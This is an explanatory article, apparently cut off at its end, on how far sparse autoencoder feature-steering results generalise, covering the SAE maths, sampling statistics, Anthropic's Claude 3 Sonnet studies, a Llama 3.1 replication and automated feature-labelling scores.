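# How far steering results from a few sparse autoencoder features extend to the whole dictionary

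## Features, steering and samples

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, the activation, for each token. A single number in that list rarely has a meaning that a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as a bridge or a coding error. They call each unit of the SAE a feature, and all the features of one SAE its dictionary. To test what a feature does, they steer it by turning it up or down while the model runs, and read the output.

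Dictionaries hold thousands to millions of features, and a typical steering study covers a few dozen to a few hundred. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. It covered 29 features "out of millions" and said that this limited its conclusions about the rest. How far such results extend to a whole dictionary depends partly on how SAEs and steering work, and partly on how the researchers selected the features.

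### From activation to features and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into one number per feature. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, feature $i$ has the activation value

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a learned encoder direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature therefore stays off unless $x$ points far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

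$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $b$ is another offset. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the features' total activation, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i \rVert$, which drives most features to zero on any given token. Many newer SAEs use a variant called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs.

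Take a toy activation of three numbers, $x = (2.0, 1.9, 2.3)$, and a dictionary of five features. Suppose the encoder gives feature 1 the value 2, feature 2 the value 3, and the other features zero. If $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and the offset is zero, the decoder returns

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 3\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.8, 2.4)$$

which misses the true activation by the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x} = (0, 0.1, -0.1)$.

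Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction could leave up to 35 per cent unexplained.

Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2 per cent of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. A steering success rate therefore depends on whether dead features are counted. If steering worked on 60 per cent of the largest dictionary's live features and dead ones counted as failures, the rate for the whole dictionary would be 21 per cent. Which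 features count as dead also depends on the sample of text, since a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead in a sample of 10 million.

### Three interventions

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Adding feature 2 of the toy dictionary with $\alpha = 4$ gives $(2.0, 4.3, 5.5)$.

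Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value $c$ whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, change the one feature inside the reconstruction, and then put the error back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Clamping feature 2 to $c = 10$ changes the toy activation to $(2.0, 6.1, 7.9)$. The feature was already at 3, so the clamp adds only 7. On a token where the feature was off, it would add the full 10. The error term is kept because otherwise the model would run on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, and the effect of steering would be mixed with errors from imperfect reconstruction.

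Ablation removes what the feature contributes. It is a clamp at zero (some researchers use the feature's average value instead):

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In the toy case this leaves $(2.0, 0.1, -0.1)$. Zero-ablating a feature that is already off changes nothing, so an ablation study can only find effects of features that its prompts activate, while adding and clamping can also test features that are off.

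Intervention strength is harder to compare across papers than the formulas suggest, because the papers set it differently. Templeton and colleagues state clamp values as multiples of the largest activation the feature reached on the SAE's training data. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to raw activation values. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on the open model Llama 3.1, adds a multiple of the feature's own output. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) adds the decoder direction with a coefficient from a fixed grid.

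| Study | What the number means | Values tried | Value that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Clamp, in multiples of the feature's maximum activation | Typically −10 to 10 | The feature's current activation |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Clamp, in raw activation units | 100 to 575 | The feature's current activation |
| Ronge and colleagues | Multiple of the feature's current output, added to it | −20 to 15 in their examples | 0 |
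| Khan and colleagues | Multiple of the decoder direction, added to the activation | 0.25 to 20 | 0 |

A coefficient of 5 sets a feature to five times its highest recorded activation under the first rule, and to six times its current activation under the third. A coefficient of 0 ablates the feature in Templeton and colleagues' method but leaves it unchanged in Ronge and colleagues' method.

Steering strengths in raw activation units are not directly comparable either. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) points out that scaling an SAE's encoder down and its decoder up to match shrinks every feature value without changing the reconstruction. Some researchers prevent this by giving every decoder direction a length of one, as in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025). Even then, the force of a given coefficient can depend on the layer. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, it scaled with the size of the model's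 activations, which was about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and about 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients pushed the activations roughly 2.5 times as hard at layer 24.

### Labels and effects

Nobody can read through millions of features, so language models write the labels. Researchers usually collect passages on which a feature fires, often those where it fires most strongly, and ask a model to briefly describe what they share. A model can then use the description to predict where the feature will fire on new text, and the label is scored on how accurate those predictions are. Language models also serve as judges. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well passages fitted a feature's description, and Jørgensen and Hansen had GPT-4o grade steered text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. Any mistakes in a judge's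 grades carry over into the success rates calculated from them.

A label made this way is evidence about which text activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could respond to something consistently and have no function in the model. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a feature's activation depends on the encoder direction $w_i$, whereas steering pushes along the decoder direction $d_i$, and these are separate sets of learned weights. Training links them, since both serve the same reconstruction, but nothing guarantees that the text that activates a feature resembles the text that the feature promotes.

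Ronge and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Llama 3.1 that was labelled "references to coffee" but also fired on the word "coffin". When they steered it strongly downwards on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Steering provided evidence of this from the model's output, which a list of coffee passages could not have done.

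Steering is a causal test, so Jørgensen and Hansen treat it as a way to confirm a label. However, Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually required setting a feature to values outside the range it reached on ordinary text. They suspected this was because they were changing one feature alone when several related ones would normally fire together. A successful steer therefore shows what a direction can do at unusual values. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does when the model runs undisturbed, which ablation tests more directly.

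### The cost of steering everything

Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest coefficient at which each feature made the model refuse noticeably more requests. They ran each of eight non-zero coefficients on 100 prompts, so one feature takes 800 completions and 100 features take 80,000. The unsteered baseline adds very few completions because all the features share it.

Applying the same design to a whole dictionary of 16,384 features, the smallest size they used, would take about 13.1 million completions. A dictionary of 131,072 features, their largest, would take about 105 million, and the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with 34 million features, would take nearly 27 billion. At ten completions a second, 100 features would take a little over two hours, the 16,384-feature dictionary 15 days, and the Claude dictionary 85 years. Each completion would also need a grade, and the results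 would cover only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

Steering every feature in one of the smaller dictionaries is feasible if each feature is tested less thoroughly. With one coefficient and ten prompts per feature, covering 16,384 features would take about 164,000 completions, but the result for each feature would be very noisy. Most researchers have preferred to measure a few features well, so they have had to choose which ones to test.

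### Random samples and selected ones

A sampling frame is the list of features from which a study draws its sample. It may be the whole dictionary, but it is often narrower, such as only the live features, the labeled features, or the features that passed an earlier test. In a simple random sample, every feature on the list has the same chance of selection, which allows statistical conclusions about the list but not about features left off it.

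Suppose a researcher draws 100 features at random and steering succeeds on 50. The standard error of that proportion is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the features in the frame would respond to the same test. The size of the frame barely affects this interval. For a sample of $n$ features from a frame of $N$, the exact formula multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, which is 0.997 for a dictionary of 16,384 and almost exactly 1 for one of 34 million. Halving the width of the interval takes 400 features, or 320,000 completions in the design of Khan and colleagues, compared with 13.1 million for the complete sweep.

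If the researcher had picked the 100 features by hand, the same 50 successes would not support such an interval. The test would show only that at least 50 of the dictionary's 16,384 features respond and at least 50 do not, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.3 and 99.7 per cent. Hand-picking usually favours success, because people choose features that look promising, but estimating by how much requires testing some of the features they passed over.

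Selecting features by a fixed rule has the same consequence, even when the rule is public and sensible. Khan and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they fired on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, kept the top 300, and then dropped those that barely changed the model's output. This left between 75 and 300 features, depending on the model and layer. When 88 of 100 features in one of these sets pass the test, the 88 per cent rate applies to features that got through both filters, and a feature irrelevant to refusal would probably fail each one.

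*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses both random and selected samples. To compare features with single neurons, Templeton and colleagues drew 100 of each at random and measured how well a description predicted their activations. For steering, they chose features of interest, and they note that the ones they examined most closely are not representative. The random sample therefore supports a general claim about how well descriptions predict activations, while the steering results show only that some features have striking effects. Selection was the right method for showing this, because a random draw of 100 from 34 million features would almost certainly have missed the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

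A steering result from a random sample of features can be extended to the rest of the set the sample was drawn from. Extending it to other dictionaries requires separate evidence, however many features are sampled, because each dictionary belongs to one place in one model and depends on its size and training method. Ronge and colleagues had the impression that steering worked best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1, produced chaotic text in the early ones and did little in the late ones. They lacked the resources for a systematic count, but if the pattern is real, a success rate from a middle layer would be too high for most of the model.

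Even for the sampled features, results may not carry over to other prompts and coefficients. A study that tries eight coefficients and counts a feature as steerable if any of them works will report a higher rate than one that fixes a single coefficient in advance, and part of the difference can be luck. If an inert feature had an independent one-in-twenty chance of passing the threshold at each coefficient, it would pass at least once in eight tries about a third of the time. Jørgensen and Hansen guard against this by using some of the responses to choose each feature's coefficient and the others for scoring. The choice of prompts also determines which behaviour counts as success. Khan and colleagues measured refusals, so a feature for cooking terms could fail on all 100 of their prompts even if it changed every recipe the model writes.

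## Hand-picked features in Claude 3 Sonnet and a replication on Llama 3.1

Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. Their group's previous SAE study had used a one-layer model, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial one. Claude 3 Sonnet was in commercial use, so a few clear demonstrations on it were enough to show that the method could work at that scale. Templeton and colleagues introduced their first examples as evidence that interpretable features exist, and left claims about most features for later.

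### Steering demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet

The dictionaries had up to 34 million features, too many to read through, so Templeton and colleagues usually started with a concept. They gave Claude a prompt about it and looked at the features that fired most strongly, using automatically written labels as a guide. When the top features tracked punctuation or particular words, they used sets of prompts instead and kept only features that fired on all the relevant prompts and none of the irrelevant ones. They also looked at features whose decoder directions were close to that of an interesting feature, and in some cases ranked features by their estimated effect on Claude's next word.

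Ranking features by estimated effect favours those that will respond to steering. Searching by prompt probably does too, since a feature that fires only on one concept seems more likely to have a recognisable effect than one that fires on a mix of unrelated ones.

The search for a Golden Gate Bridge feature shows how much choice was involved. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The well-known demonstration uses the first. Steering all five would have given a small but fair test of how often this kind of search finds a feature that works for steering.

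The table lists some of the results, with clamp values in multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

| Feature | Dictionary | Clamp | Change in Claude's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 34 million | 10 | Claude described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 1 million | 5 | Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Code error | 1 million | 3 | Claude produced an error message for correct code |
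| Code error | 1 million | −5 | Claude gave the result that faulty code would have had without its bug |
| Addition | 1 million | 5 | Claude gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 1 million | 5 | Claude lavishly praised a user for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Gender bias awareness | 34 million | 5 | Claude referred to a nurse as "she" and discussed the history of nursing |

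Templeton and colleagues had good reason to take these results seriously. They interpreted each feature from the text on which it fires, then steered it on prompts where it was off. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the steered output will match the interpretation, so a match is real evidence for the interpretation.

Some of the effects were sensitive to the prompt, however. With the code error feature clamped to −5, Claude ignored a bug. When Templeton and colleagues added one more input marker to the end of the same prompt, Claude rewrote the code without the bug. They called this effect somewhat delicate.

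### Random features, tested without steering

Templeton and colleagues also sampled features at random, but did not steer with them. They compared a random subset of the 1-million-feature dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers, to check that the SAE had not just rediscovered single neurons. For 82 per cent of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They then read through 50 random features and 50 random neurons, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features.

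The automated comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons gave the same result. On average, descriptions predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. Random features also scored higher than neurons when Claude 3 Opus graded how closely the activating text fitted each description.

All these measurements concern when a feature fires. If Templeton and colleagues had also steered the same 100 features, they would have had a first estimate of how often steering works, accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

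Even with an accurate success rate for steering with features, a user would not know how often they could steer a chosen concept, because the dictionary may have no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that appear rarely in the training data were the most likely to lack a feature.

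### Twenty-nine features related to social bias

In October 2024 Anthropic moved from single examples to benchmarks. *Evaluating feature steering* used 29 of the about 12 million live features in the largest dictionary, or roughly one in 400,000. Anthropic chose them because they fire on text about social bias or political ideology. It described no fixed rule for choosing among the features on this theme, so another researcher could not reconstruct the list of candidates.

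*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists all the hand-picked features. Most concern gender, age, discrimination, political views or neutrality, but others concern Asian food, American history, agreement and refusal. At least two had already appeared in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one for gender bias awareness and one for expressions of empathy such as "yeah, me too". Templeton and colleagues had steered the gender feature successfully, so the sample included a feature already known to respond to steering.

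Anthropic varied the steering factor between −20 and 20, a range it called arbitrary. It measured general capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and with PubMedQA, which tests biomedical knowledge. It measured bias with BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that scores nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Anthropic sampled Claude's answer to every question ten times to estimate the probability of each answer.

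Steering between about −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy for any of the 29 features. Accuracy dropped sharply outside this range, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot". Results on PubMedQA were similar, although Durmus describes the range there as only "mostly shared" across the features.

If the 29 features had been a random sample, a result in which all of them kept capability intact would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 90 per cent of features in the whole dictionary do so. When a share $p$ of features keep capability intact, the chance that 29 random ones all do is $p^{29}$, which falls below 5 per cent once $p$ is below about 0.90.

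The calculation does not apply because the sample was not random. But Anthropic chose the features for their subject and had no obvious reason to favour ones that do little damage to capabilities, so the capability result may extend further than the bias results do. The main doubt is about kinds of features missing from the list. For example, steering a feature for grammar or for the format of multiple-choice questions might lower exam scores much more.

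### Effects on bias and their side effects

Within the sweet spot, many features changed the answers that their labels would suggest. As the factor rose from −5 to 5, the feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, while the feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. (Anthropic writes "per cent" but appears to mean points, since it describes a drop from 25 per cent to near zero as a decrease of 25 per cent.)

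The same features also had effects that their labels don't suggest. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it does not appear to fire on text about immigration. A feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised that share by only 3.9 points. If Anthropic had tested only one feature, chosen because its label mentions immigration, it would have concluded that steering barely affects Claude's answers on the subject.

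The gender bias awareness feature had seemed to work as intended in the nurse demonstration. On BBQ, increasing it from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, so the side effect was larger than the intended effect. A single prompt about a nurse could not have shown this. Durmus reports that, on a similar prompt at a factor of 12, Claude discussed women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence about the nurse.

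Side effects like these may not be caused by the SAE. Durmus reports that Anthropic also told Claude in the prompt which views to hold, without steering any features. Claude gave anti-immigration answers 51 per cent of the time when the prompt described general opposition to abortion, compared with 16 per cent when it described general support for abortion rights. Claude may associate views on abortion with views on immigration, in which case any method that changes one is likely to change the other.

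The most promising features were one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives. Turning up either one tended to reduce bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature cut the age bias score by 17 per cent, the disability score by 7 per cent, and the overall score by about 3 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

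Anthropic picked these two features after seeing the results for all 29. Each feature was tested on nine bias categories, which gives 261 combinations, and the best results among that many are usually partly due to luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because it is consistent across the nine categories, but the effect would probably be smaller on new questions. A second test of only these two features would settle this with little work.

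Anthropic acknowledged several limits of the study. It had tested only a few features on a few evaluations, and had tried only one size of dictionary. Ten samples per question gave noisy estimates, and multiple-choice tests capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. Anthropic had also steered Claude while it read the question as well as while it answered. It concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

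### Whether harmless features do anything

Ronge and colleagues object to the sweet spot because MMLU accuracy shows whether steering damages the model, not whether it has its intended effect. So the features may have scored well because steering them did very little.

Anthropic's other tests resolve this objection for some features. The anti-abortion feature changed half the answers on abortion within the steering range where MMLU accuracy held. The objection is stronger for features like the one for immigrants taking jobs, which barely changed the answers on its own subject. We can learn little from such features about whether steering can be both effective and harmless.

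This problem becomes more serious when someone extends the result to the whole dictionary. Anthropic refers to Templeton and colleagues for the details of its method, and their clamps scale with a feature's maximum activation. If a feature never fired on the reference text, its maximum is zero, so clamping it to five times that maximum leaves it at zero. Every such feature would pass the capability test. In a dictionary where 65 per cent of the features are dead, a high pass rate could come largely from features that steering never changed. A useful rate would count a feature as a success only if steering it changes the intended behaviour and leaves capability intact at the same coefficient.

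### The replication on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so they used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. It has one SAE with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The total, 1,048,576 features, is the same as in Anthropic's smallest dictionary, but the features are spread across all the layers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels.

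The researchers who ran the replication on Llama 3.1 first looked for a counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge feature that had a concrete meaning and a normal pattern of activation. They chose a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on test sentences more closely related to coffee.

Steering with the coffee feature also worked. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when Ronge and colleagues turned the feature up to a coefficient of 2. When they turned it down to −2, a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink ended in "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". Features for regret, for lists and for the phrase "would have" gave similarly good results. With the regret feature turned up, Llama completed "The best thing that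 ever happened to me was" with the day the narrator lost their sight.

Other labels were too narrow. A feature labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on exposure in photography, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings. A feature labelled "Morocco" responded to the letters "mor". Turning it up changed Llama's answer to a question about a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, as the label suggests. But on the prompt "My day starts", turning it up made Llama repeat the word "morning".

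The "references to coffee" feature in layer 29 also fires on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues also amplified it on the prompt "My favorite drink is". At a coefficient of 10, Llama wrote fluently about drinking coffee, and the text was still readable at 20. Anyone who tested the feature only on prompts about drinks would have recorded a success and accepted the label. The funeral prompt exposed the mistake because Ronge and colleagues already suspected it and chose a prompt where the two readings of the feature imply different outputs.

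Two more features, in layers 6 and 19, have the same label. At a coefficient of 5, the layer 19 feature produced a normal paragraph about coffee, the layer 6 feature produced little more than the word "coffee" repeated, and the layer 29 feature left the margarita in place. With the same coefficient for all three, the success rate would be one in three at 5 and two in three at 10, even though each feature can make Llama write about coffee.

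### Five coffee features in one layer

Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Larger dictionaries often divide one broad feature into several narrower ones, so Ronge and colleagues checked whether the five labels described real differences between the features. They wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew" for the label about wine and coffee, and measured how strongly each feature fired on each list.

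If the labels were accurate, each list should have activated the feature with the matching label most strongly. This happened for two of the five lists, while matching labels to features at random would get one right on average. On the wine and coffee list, the feature with that label had the fourth-highest activation.

The test was somewhat ill-suited to the wine and coffee feature. In another experiment, Ronge and colleagues found that the feature fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word is "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A list of isolated drink names would therefore hardly activate it. The feature seems to concern the act of drinking, which its label only partly conveys.

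Steering separated the five features better than the word lists did. The table shows the first drink in Llama's completion of "My favorite drink is".

| Label of the feature in layer 18 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 5 | Coefficient 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Margarita | Cold water | Wine |
| Coffee and related terms | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
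| Cafes and coffee culture | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | Margarita | Coffee | An invented "dark roast" made from tea leaves |

These results have an advantage over most others in this section because Ronge and colleagues steered every feature in the layer whose label mentions coffee, rather than selecting ones that worked well or badly. Steering produced mentions of coffee for three of the five features at a coefficient of 2 and for four at a coefficient of 5. But there are only five features, all on one subject, and each result rests on one short completion.

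Ronge and colleagues ran one larger check of this kind. They found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers, and every one fired on at least part of some coffee-related word. This result supports the labels and covers every feature on a clearly defined list, but the test was very lenient. One feature labelled "words related to coffee" passed even though it fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica" among the terms tested.

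### Features that fire almost everywhere

Some features fire so often that their labels cannot be right. Ronge and colleagues list six that are active on more than 90 per cent of tokens. One, in layer 15, has a label about climate change but fires on 96.67 per cent of all tokens. A language model that reads only the passages where such a feature fires most strongly can easily miss how often it fires elsewhere.

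Other features fire most strongly on the special marker that opens every text, sometimes far more strongly than on any ordinary word. Surprisingly, steering these features still often had the effect their labels predicted, though the results were somewhat more erratic than usual. When Ronge and colleagues turned down one such feature, for monetary values, Llama still wrote about interest rates but left out the figures. An odd activation pattern is therefore a reason to distrust a feature's label, but much weaker evidence that steering will fail.

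The six features in the list are examples, so they do not show how common the problem is. Counting all such features would be easier than steering them, because it takes only a record of when each feature fires.

### From baseball to soccer

Ronge and colleagues also found that steering effects changed strangely with the coefficient. On the prompt "My favorite sport is", Llama normally wrote about baseball. When they steered with the only tennis feature in layer 16, Llama wrote about soccer at a coefficient of 1 and about tennis at a coefficient of 2.

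A feature for the effects of coffee on health behaved similarly. The output mentioned coffee at a coefficient of 5 and hot tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar had begun to break down. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed Llama's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

The switch to soccer may have little to do with the tennis feature. Llama's words are sampled partly at random, and a small push in almost any direction can change which sport comes first. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed, but even their unsteered completions of "My favorite drink is" differ. The one in the main text goes on to describe mojito recipes, and the one in the appendix describes memories of drinking mojitos with friends and family. One completion at each coefficient is too few to tell whether the switch to soccer is a real effect of the tennis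 feature or this kind of noise. Twenty completions at each coefficient and a comparison with a random direction of the same strength would have helped.

The robin is harder to explain away because it appeared at three coefficients. The label "airborne topics" may be the problem, since it doesn't make clear which bird the model should name.

The useful range of coefficients also varied more than in Anthropic's study. The feature for coffee and health was already failing at 8, while some features had no visible effect below 10. Part of the difference may come from the units, since Templeton and colleagues scaled the steering factor to each feature's own maximum, which would tend to even out differences between features.

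### The argument about cherry-picked examples

Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's basic results on another model and accept that they are real. But they argue that SAE researchers tend to show the best features and leave the proportion of poor ones unclear. They also argue that a company has a greater duty to report fully when outsiders cannot examine its model.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether Anthropic's claim that "features can be used to steer large models" means that some features can or that a typical feature can. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is enough to prove the first, but no number of hand-picked examples can prove the second. Templeton and colleagues' caution about their examples fits the first reading, but a reader who sees only the demonstrations could easily come away with the second.

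The same reasoning applies to the failures. The "coff" and "mor" features show that some labels are wrong, so a researcher who trusts every label will sometimes steer the wrong thing. They do not show that even one label in a hundred is wrong. Ronge and colleagues offer their examples only as a warning against hasty generalisation. A few successes and a few failures among more than a million features are compatible with almost any success rate.

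Ronge and colleagues reply that in safety-critical settings, even a few shortcomings that are easy to detect are a cause for concern. An engineer who relies on a feature to suppress dangerous instructions needs it to work on prompts that nobody has tried yet, and evidence that most features work would help little if this one failed.

The reply is strong against anyone who proposes to choose features by their labels and use them without further tests. One counterexample shows that this is unsafe, and the "coff" feature is a particularly good one because it passes an obvious test. The reply is weaker against someone who has thoroughly tested the single feature they plan to use, since a bad label elsewhere in the dictionary does not make that feature worse. Anthropic takes a similar position, saying that steered models would need careful evaluation before deployment.

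The reply also depends on the failures being easy to find, which is partly a matter of how common they are. Suppose that one label in a thousand were badly wrong. Someone who opened 50 features at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one bad label, and would be extremely unlikely to find three. If Ronge and colleagues had found their three misleading labels this way, that would be strong evidence of a much higher failure rate. But they do not report how many features they looked at, and they searched partly by theme, so the calculation cannot be done for their examples.

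Ronge and colleagues end by saying they would like steering to be judged by its effects on output, much as drugs are. Regulators approve drugs without a full account of how they work, provided that trials have measured their benefits and side effects across varied groups of patients. A drug trial also has to define which patients it enrolled and report those who did not improve. The equivalent for steering is to fix the list of features in advance and publish the result for every feature tested.

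## Labelling millions of features and scoring the labels by intervention

Automated labelling avoids hand-picking because the same program runs on every feature in a dictionary. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline for this, first posted in October 2024 and described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). The pipeline writes each label from text on which the feature fires, and most of its scores test the label on more text of the same kind. Intervention scoring instead tests whether the label describes how steering the feature changes the model's output.

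### Simulating activations from a label

The older method was designed for neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a label for a neuron from passages that activate it. GPT-4 then received only the label and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$:

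$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A label can be wrong and still score fairly well. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the newer pipeline, described a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is "the word stop" and the test sentence is "Don't stop at the bus stop". The feature fires on the first "stop", while the label predicts that it fires on both. If each word counts as one token, the correlation between the predicted and actual firing is still 0.63.

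OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in its GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that the labels describe a neuron's response to the input and leave out its effects later in the model.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether labelled neurons fired on all and only the text that their labels describe, and whether intervening on those neurons changed how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons they described had little or no effect. This result is about neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, so it does not settle how well SAE labels predict the effects of steering, but it is a good reason to measure those effects separately.

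### From activating text to labels

Paulo and colleagues start by running 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recording where each feature fires. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the Gemma dictionaries with about 131,000 features, on average 15 per cent of the features in each layer never fired, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times.

These percentages depend heavily on the text used. Only 5 per cent of features never fired when passages were 1,024 tokens long instead of 256, and 1 per cent never fired when the text was closer to the SAEs' training data.

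Llama 3.1 70B then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each for every feature, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short label. The choice of passages affects the label's accuracy. When given the strongest activations of one feature, the model wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. It wrote a broader label, which also covered "buff" and "Buffy", when given a random sample of the same feature's activations. The broader label identified activating passages with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the narrow one.

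### Detection and fuzzing

Both of the main activation-based scores use yes-or-no questions instead of a predicted number for every token. In detection, a language model reads the label and a few passages, then decides which passages activate the feature. For each feature, the main tests used 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not.

Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right words. The language model sees passages with either the activating tokens or the wrong tokens marked, and decides which markings fit the label. One feature in an early layer had a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of only 0.43. Its label, about verbs that link a subject to more information, described the right kind of word but was too vague to identify the right passages.

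Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that take less compute. Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict, and embedding scoring compares numerical representations of the label and each passage.

The automated labels had median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while random labels scored 0.51 on both. Human-written labels for 100 features scored about the same as the automated ones. When people graded 81 labels against the activating text, their grades had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

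Both scores have a weakness, which is that they use random passages as the examples where the feature is off. Most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of the text, so a random passage rarely comes close to activating them. The "references to coffee" feature that also fires on "coffin" would probably pass detection, because few random passages mention either word. Paulo and colleagues suggest making the tests harder by using passages that activate similar features.

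### Intervention scoring

Intervention scoring gives each feature a new label, based on its effect on the output. The procedure for one feature is as follows:

1. Paulo and colleagues sample 40 passages on which the feature fires, from weak activations to strong ones, and cut each passage off at the first token where it fires.
2. They use ten of these prompts to write the label. They add the feature's decoder direction at the last token and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. Llama 3.1 8B reads the lists and writes a short label, such as "numbers".
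3. On the other 30 prompts, the model writes up to eight tokens with steering and up to eight without.
4. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training, reads each text followed by a statement that it contains an amplified amount of something. The probability that it gives to the label as the missing words shows how well the label fits.

The score $S$ is the average increase in the log probability of the label $z$ when the scoring model reads steered text $i$ instead of normal text $g$:

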